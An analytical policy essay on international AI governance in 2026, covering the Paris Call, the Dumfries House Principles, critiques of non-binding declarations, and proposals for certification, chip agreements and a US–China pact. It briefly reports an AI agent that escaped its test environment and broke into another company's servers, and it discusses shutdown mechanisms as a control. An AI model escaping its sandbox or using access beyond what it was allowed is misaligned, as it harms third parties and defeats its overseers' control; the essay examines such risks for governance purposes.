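President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The French president's office's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) is dated the same day and refers to both the Seoul pledge and the September call as groundwork.

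The signatories of the Paris Call promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agree to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to create a public repository that could include test methods. This could be quite useful, because a government can't tell which model is more dangerous if one developer reports that its model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks and another reports 60% on a different set. But the Paris Call sets no date for the framework and doesn't specify who decides which findings are sensitive.

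The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. The effect of this commitment depends on what the authorities require. A developer selling in Europe has to satisfy the AI Office anyway. In the United States, the framework for reviewing frontier models is secret and voluntary, so the commitment may add little there.

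In the most specific promise, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. The industry had opposed a similar requirement in California's SB 1047, but OpenAI and Anthropic accepted this one voluntarily.

If an AI agent escapes from a test environment and enters another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, a mechanism that cuts off the agent's access to its model could end the intrusion within seconds, provided somebody notices it. But the Paris Call doesn't specify what should trigger a shutdown or how long it should last. A company could install the mechanism, decide that the danger was acceptable and never use it. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded. For those copies, developers only acknowledge the risk that users will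 remove a model's safeguards, and add that any response should preserve the benefits of open development.

The Paris Call's promises on incidents are weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Unlike the EU code, the Paris Call sets no deadline for reporting an incident. The one firmer promise is that governments will provide secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

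Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared risk limits. The text supports this criticism, since it never names an ability that would make a model too dangerous to train or release. Governments had agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds, so the omission is hard to excuse by lack of time. A defender could reply that states need comparable tests before they can agree on a limit, and the Paris Call does promise those tests. But the promise would be more convincing with a date for choosing the limits.

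### Who signed in Paris

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries, which are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, which are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations or research institutes signed too, including Bengio's LawZero. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out Sakana AI. The Canadian page says the list was still changing, which probably explains the added countries but not the omission of Sakana AI.

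The two lists cover the critical adopters less well than the 2024 Seoul pledge did. All five of the best-resourced frontier developers signed at Seoul, but only OpenAI and Anthropic appear on either list. No Chinese company appears, although Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed at Seoul. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft appears on either list.

Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although both had signed the White House accord in September. xAI and Nvidia also stayed out. Their reasons are unclear. Meta had also refused to sign the EU code, citing legal uncertainty, and the Paris Call would have added a promise to comply with national standards under official oversight. Legal uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for Google, which signed the whole EU code. Both companies may have preferred to follow the US government, which did not sign in Paris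 even though the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. But the lack of a US government signature did not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft from signing.

China signed the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025 and Britain did not, partly because Britain thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. In November 2026 Britain joined, at least according to the Dutch list, and China did not. The 2025 text was about inclusion and access to AI, which suits China's appeal to developing countries, while the 2026 text asks developers to accept evaluation and oversight. Britain also had a different prime minister by then, so the wording may not be the only reason it joined.

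### Duties or a veto

Companies that sign a declaration alongside governments may accept duties, but they may also gain influence over its content. Some evidence comes from comparing the September call, which only public officials signed, with the Paris Call. Five of the six countries on the first Paris list had signed both calls.

| Subject | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies should make it mandatory | Not explicitly required |
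| Outside evaluation | Evaluators should have enough access to assess risks | Endorsed in general, but developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories recognise the value of sharing information |
| International body | UN members should explore one that can set standards and enable verification | Signatories see value in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help |
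| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers commit to having mechanisms |
| Whistleblowers | Not mentioned | Governments commit to secure channels |

The Paris text is weaker on the first four subjects. Its sentence on outside evaluation is especially generous to companies because it includes the words "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets outsiders run a few tests could argue that it has nothing to change.

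This pattern is what one would expect if the companies had bargained over the wording, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the final texts don't show who asked for which words. France, which hosted the Paris meeting and had not signed the September call, may have wanted milder language itself. Governments may also have softened the text in the hope of winning over the United States. The Élysée and Dutch versions include "verification" in a list of urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. This suggests that the wording was still unsettled near the end, though it could equally be a clerical error.

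The companies had no veto over the Paris Call, since Google and Meta refused to sign and the other signatories went ahead without them. In the Kimberley Process, by contrast, a single government can block a decision. If every leading developer had held a veto in Paris, the text would presumably have become weaker until Google and Meta could accept it. Each company could still withhold its name, and the more the hosts wanted that name, the more bargaining power the company had.

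The September call lists what companies should do, but no company promised to do it. In return for milder wording in the Paris text, governments got public promises from OpenAI and Anthropic to have shutdown mechanisms and to disclose known risks. As with the White House accord, a company that breaks its promises could be sued for misleading the public. A court might find most of the Paris text too vague to support such a lawsuit, but the promise on shutdown mechanisms is fairly specific.

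### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters in Scotland, on 17 September. The attendees included Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, OpenAI finance chief Sarah Friar, the British minister for AI and people from Anthropic, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026). The Ditchley Foundation, which runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with participants.

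*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the principles. According to them, AI is an essential engine of human progress, but it must serve people and the environment, and caution at the frontier is common sense. They also state that nobody should hold unaccountable power over the technology and that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, in the physical world as well as online. People should share its benefits and burdens fairly, and it should create more fulfilling work and widen access to education.

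The concern for the environment, which is missing from both the September call and the Paris Call, reflects the host's interests. The King's Foundation statement *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026) also mentions learning from the natural world.

It is doubtful whether anyone signed the principles the way companies signed the Paris Call. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. But The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names them, along with Amazon, only as companies whose staff took part, and Faisal says the document has no list of signatories. It is therefore safer to call the companies contributors.

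The King said the talks included "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement." The companies could evidently influence the text, but outsiders cannot tell what they changed because the talks were confidential. Without a list of signatories, nobody can easily hold a particular company to the result either. This makes the companies less accountable than the arrangement in Paris did, where they may also have influenced the wording but at least put their names to it.

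The principles offer values and limits against which people can judge their choices, and the Ditchley Foundation says openly that they do not prescribe a regulatory system. That approach is reasonable for a foundation, but it makes breaches hard to identify. If a developer released a powerful model after two weeks of testing, its critics could call the release reckless and its managers could call it prudent, both citing the principle about caution. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said engineers still had to put them into practice. This would include deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and making sure people can intervene when something goes wrong.

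### The "crying wolf" problem

Repeated declarations may do harm even if each one is sensible. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi, a philosopher of technology, compares declarations to money. When a central bank prints more money but the economy doesn't produce more, each unit buys less. Similarly, when governments issue more declarations without more enforcement, each one has less effect on what people expect and do. Floridi was writing before the autumn of 2026, about earlier texts such as those from Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi.

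Aesop's shepherd boy lies about the wolf until nobody believes him. Floridi thinks the danger behind AI warnings is real each time, but listeners stop responding because they have learned that nobody will act on them. Companies lose nothing by joining a declaration and might damage their reputations by refusing, so they sign and change very little. The public may see this activity and assume that somebody is in charge, which reduces the pressure for binding rules.

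Some of the evidence from autumn 2026 fits this account well. Mistral signed in Paris even though it had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety policy. The Paris Call praises the Seoul commitments but does not address which companies kept them. Faisal's headline calls the Dumfries principles "rules" that the companies "agreed", though the principles create no obligations.

Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call, are harder to explain on Floridi's account. If signing has no drawbacks and refusing is risky, both should have signed. Their absence suggests that they expected signing to have drawbacks, such as the possible legal consequences of a public promise, or that refusing did them less damage than Floridi assumes.

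### Soft rules that become binding

Floridi does not oppose all non-binding rules, which lawyers call soft law. He distinguishes *iterative* soft law, which prepares the way for binding rules, from *substitutive* soft law, which takes their place. Europe's data protection law followed decades of non-binding frameworks, and the AI Act drew on earlier ethical principles. He proposes four signs that a text is iterative:

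1. It has an expiry date or a procedure for review.
2. It describes itself as preparation for a binding rule, with a timeline.
3. It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
4. It requires some monitoring or reporting.

In Floridi's view, a text that meets none of these conditions is almost certainly substitutive, while one that meets all four may still fail if governments lose interest. The September call and the Paris Call both partly meet the third condition, because they separate the tasks of companies from those of governments. The Paris Call also partly meets the fourth by promising to publish evaluation results, though nobody has to report on whether the signatories keep their other promises. Neither text has a review date or a timeline for legislation. The Dumfries principles fall further short of the conditions, since they disclaim any regulatory purpose and are not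 tied to named signatories.

The Seoul commitments, which Floridi classes as substitutive, provide the best reply to his argument. California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish the kind of safety policy that companies had promised in Seoul. Floridi accepts that his argument would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely, and SB 53 is some evidence that they can. But SB 53 is one state's law, not an international agreement, and of the Seoul promises it enacted only those that companies found easiest to keep, leaving out the promise to stop.

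By that reasoning, the shutdown promise is a good candidate for legislation because it is specific, an inspector could test it, and companies that have publicly accepted it would struggle to tell a legislature that it is impossible. A law could add what the Paris Call lacks, such as rules on when a company must use the shutdown mechanism. Britain's coming G20 presidency may offer another opportunity, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. The United States and China are both G20 members, so that agreement could include the two home states missing in September and November.

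## Proposals for binding the companies

Researchers have proposed several ways to turn AI companies' promises into obligations that a company cannot drop when its strategy changes. The proposals differ mainly in whether they bind the state where a company has its headquarters, the company itself, buyers of advanced chips, or the members of a joint body in which companies have seats. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026, including one by the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, focus on an agreement between the United States and China.

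By December 2026, governments had not implemented any of these designs internationally. Most of the designs would need American consent to cover the leading companies, and none could withdraw an open-weight model after people had downloaded it.

### Certifying the home state

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than companies. They borrowed the idea from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation. In aviation, an international body writes standards for pilots' licences, and national authorities issue the licences. China recognises a foreign licence only if the rules it was issued under meet those standards.

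For AI, the scheme would work in five steps:

1. States with leading developers set up regulators and agree with other states on minimum standards.
2. Each member state licenses large models, the companies that train them and big data centres. The paper suggests thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for a model, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. A licensed data centre may not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.
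3. The IAIO checks whether each state has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips to those states.
5. After some time, a state must write these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step is meant to solve a common problem with sanctions, which is that each government wants the others to bear the cost of imposing them. If every member's law already contains the restrictions, punishment is automatic, and a government that wants to avoid it has to persuade the others to change the rules. The Montreal Protocol's trade clause worked similarly. Trager and colleagues warn, however, that if a few key markets left, others might follow and the stricter version could collapse.

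A small country without an AI regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while its own authorities imposed any penalties. Countries with frontier companies would probably do their own monitoring, because international inspectors might learn trade secrets and pass them to rivals. The IAIO would therefore depend on American and Chinese regulators for information about the companies that matter most, a weakness it would share with the Kimberley Process.

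Trager and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. The IAIO could judge a state by results as well as by its laws, as the money-laundering body does when it assesses eleven outcomes. It could also gather some evidence of its own by keeping a register of who owns AI chips. A state with doubts about another could run separate checks, as the US aviation regulator does. These measures would make it harder to hide a large training run, but a register of chips can't show whether the resulting model is safe.

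A later proposal would give outsiders more power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of any development above a compute threshold. The audits would cover a company's models, security and management, and the network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The US government would have to let a partly foreign network stop an American company's work, which looks very unlikely. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that at the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House's Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight.

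Even a willing IAIO would struggle to certify either country today. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, regards China's WAICO as a challenge to the British and American institutes that test models (NIPP 2026). If WAICO ever issued certificates as well as the IAIO, a state that failed one body's test could apply to the other.

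### Private certifiers and liability protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball proposes that a government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose to join, and those that did and met a higher standard of care would get protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) over their customers' misuse of their models.

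If a fraudster used a model to empty people's bank accounts and the victims sued the developer, a certified developer would have a defence that an uncertified one lacked. The defence would be limited, because Ball would leave civil rights and consumer protection law in force. The defence would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, since no customer had misused OpenAI's agent.

Ball prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models because models change too quickly. Developers update some models almost every week, and thresholds based on training computation missed early reasoning models that were plainly at the frontier. Rules for a whole company can also cover models it uses only internally, which would avoid one difficulty in applying the EU's AI Act to the Hugging Face case.

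Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers might choose the most lenient one, and the industry's concentration increases that risk. If there were only five developers, a certifier that failed one of them would lose a fifth of its potential customers.

To guard against a "race to the bottom", Ball would have the government authorise and oversee every certifier. Officials could presumably withdraw a lax certifier's authority, but only if they knew enough to recognise lax work. Yet Ball argues for private bodies partly on the grounds that government regulators can't adapt quickly enough to AI. The scheme would still need a capable public agency, though perhaps a smaller one than direct regulation would.

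Certifiers could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. Like this plan, the White House accord of September 2026 requires outside auditors, but it doesn't require the government to approve them, and it gives companies no protection from lawsuits in return.

### Conditional access to chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) takes nuclear power as its model. It proposes an International AI Agency to check how states regulate frontier developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified regulatory system could not import the most advanced chips. A government could likewise stop a domestic company from building up a large stock of chips unless the company accepted oversight.

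The case for this design is that chip production is even more concentrated than AI development. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, according to Belfield, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has six to fifty-nine manufacturers. By 2030 the largest training runs could also use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did, on tens of millions of chips drawing five gigawatts of power. Few companies could afford that, and a data centre of that size would be hard to hide.

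Auditors would check compliance using a register of each chip's unique number and owner. They would carry out random audits to check that no chips had gone missing, and could also send coded challenges to chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work.

Existing American chip controls restrict Chinese buyers however well China regulates its developers. Under Belfield's plan, China could buy advanced chips if it met the standard, so Beijing would have a reason to meet it. Washington would have to give up a commercial and military advantage in return, but recent policy seems aimed at protecting that advantage. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according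 to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Such a group could later run a chip agreement, but this one formed for a different purpose.

The plan would be much less effective if developers stopped needing so many advanced chips. Belfield concedes this, and says better algorithms or training spread across many sites could reduce that need. He answers that performance has followed computing power for many years and that growth can continue until at least 2030. The evidence from China is mixed, because its leading developers still depend on Nvidia chips but Z.ai says it can now do more with a smaller model. A supply of Chinese-made chips would also weaken the agreement, even if frontier models still needed as many chips as Belfield expects.

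### Seats for companies

Some international bodies already give companies a formal role. The boards of Gavi, which funds vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria include companies and campaign groups as well as governments. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to its environmental, social and economic chambers.

Trager and colleagues discuss all three as possible models for an AI organisation, but the board they recommend would represent states, technical experts and civil society, with no seats reserved for companies.

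The effect of giving companies seats would depend on the voting rule. If AI developers made up one of three equal chambers and decisions needed a simple majority of all votes, the other two could outvote them. If decisions needed more than two-thirds, the developers could block anything by voting together. Companies could have influence even without votes, as the diamond industry does in the Kimberley Process.

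Belfield's paper contains a more ambitious version, in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. It would start with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Participating governments would know directly how the partnership's models were trained, but they would also become developers with an interest in the project's success.

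Companies with seats could write rules that suit themselves and burden newcomers. Trager and colleagues reply that balanced chambers can limit capture, and that powerful participants may refuse to join a body in which they have little influence. Seats could also change hands. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves ten board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI body could reserve seats for the most advanced companies. But the agency's outgoing board decides which countries are most advanced. If an AI body had followed that rule in 2025, American developers might have had to vote on whether DeepSeek deserved a seat.

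The companies would also need protection from antitrust law before voting on anything that would delay their products. Interest in shared oversight has nonetheless continued. *The AI Governance Momentum* (Owono, 2026) opened a series on how governments, companies and civil society could jointly hold AI developers to account.

### Starting with Washington and Beijing

Martin and Kelly published their model in two parts in November 2026. Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that the development and deployment of frontier AI can both be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

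Their inclusion of development matters because a company can cause harm before it releases anything, as OpenAI did at Hugging Face. The argument about rationality is more open to challenge. Like the companies in Gan's model, two countries can both prefer mutual restraint and still have a reason to cheat, so the argument depends heavily on how quickly the audits would reveal cheating.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes a similar case for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would need enough confidence that the other was also constrained, but neither would have to trust the other.

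Opponents doubt that restraint is in America's interest. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why both countries invest so heavily in it. A government that expects a decisive advantage from winning will not stop because of an audit. It would have to believe that the risks of racing outweighed the advantage. Whether governments believe this may matter more to the chances of Martin and Kelly's model than inspection technology does.

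In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI progress in order to get a mutual deal on the pace of AI development. The threat could work if China still depended on American chips, but it also gives Beijing another reason to end that dependence.

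The most restrictive plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. Those two countries would agree first, and others would join later. The agreement would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed safely, but current applications would stay in use. Members of an executive council could verify compliance independently.

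MIRI proposes monitoring or prohibiting training above certain thresholds and restricting some research, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. The research restrictions deal with the main weakness in Belfield's plan, but they would be much harder to police, because a researcher can develop an algorithm on paper, without the large building and power supply that a data centre needs.

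Other proposals would prepare for an agreement without settling its terms. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., November 2026) examines lessons from past cooperation between the two countries. Two of its twelve authors worked on the 2023 certification proposal.

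Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a less demanding option, in which the two governments adopt parallel policies. Before they agreed in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, each already favoured it for its own reasons, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Parallel policies need no inspectors, but they last only as long as both governments want them.

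### Who has to agree

The designs need consent from different people, and they treat new companies differently.

| Design | Who must agree first | If the United States or China refuses | What a new company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified states | A group of states with large markets | Members can restrict trade with it, at a high cost to themselves | It needs a licence at home and may lose foreign sales if its state fails |
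| Private certifiers | One legislature, then each company | Other countries can proceed, but without most frontier companies | It can seek certification or accept ordinary liability |
| Chip agreement | The states that control chip supply, above all the United States | It fails without the United States, while China would rely on its own chips | It cannot assemble a large cluster without accepting oversight |
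| Company seats | The founding states and companies | Companies might join, but they would still have to obey their home state | It must follow rules that its competitors helped to write |
| US–China pact | Both governments | There is no pact, though either could act alone | It faces controls if its home state is a party |

Private certification needs the fewest parties to agree. An American state could try it without waiting for Congress, although Congress could override the state's law. Certification is also the least international of the designs, and its incentive, protection from lawsuits, is stronger for some companies than for others. It is worth a great deal to Google, which could have to pay billions in damages, but much less to a start-up with little money to claim.

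### A release from outside

If a company in a state outside all of these arrangements published the weights of a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, people in dozens of countries could have copies within a day.

Under jurisdictional certification, the company's home state already faces trade restrictions because it never joined, so it has little more to lose by letting the company release the model unless members have kept some penalties in reserve. Members could ban products that contain the model, but software doesn't reliably show whether a model helped write it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to evolve.

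Licensed data centres in member states would have to report high-risk uses of the model, but an attacker could avoid those data centres. For example, running a compressed copy of Kimi K3 takes only about 1% of the number of chips that would require a data centre to have a licence. Member states would have more influence over the company's next model, because they could refuse to sell the company chips.

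A member could also set conditions for legal use of the model. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for mandatory safety tests that treat Chinese models like any others. The results could help a hospital avoid a model that failed, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from using it.

Private certification would be the least effective response to the release. The company never sought the protection from lawsuits that certification offers, so it has no certificate to lose, and victims might find it hard to collect damages abroad. A certifier could still require American companies that build products on the model to add safeguards. In 2025 Ball thought that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change. He also warned against expecting any system to control all AI development.

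A chip agreement would have the best chance of preventing the release, because it could stop the training run. If the company had rented chips in a member state, auditors might have noticed an undeclared run months before it had weights to publish. If it had used chips from a non-member, auditors would probably have learned of the model only when the public did.

A body with company seats could organise a response to an outside company, but it could not order that company to do anything. Cloud providers on the board could agree not to host the outsider's model, and developers could give hospitals and banks early access to their own best models for finding and repairing flaws. The body could also offer the outsider a seat before its next release, though this might reward it for ignoring the rules.

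A pact like the one Martin and Kelly propose might catch the problem through audits during development if the company were American or Chinese. For a company based elsewhere, the American and Chinese governments would have to pressure its home state. Together they would be well placed to do so, because they could threaten that state's access to both countries' chips.
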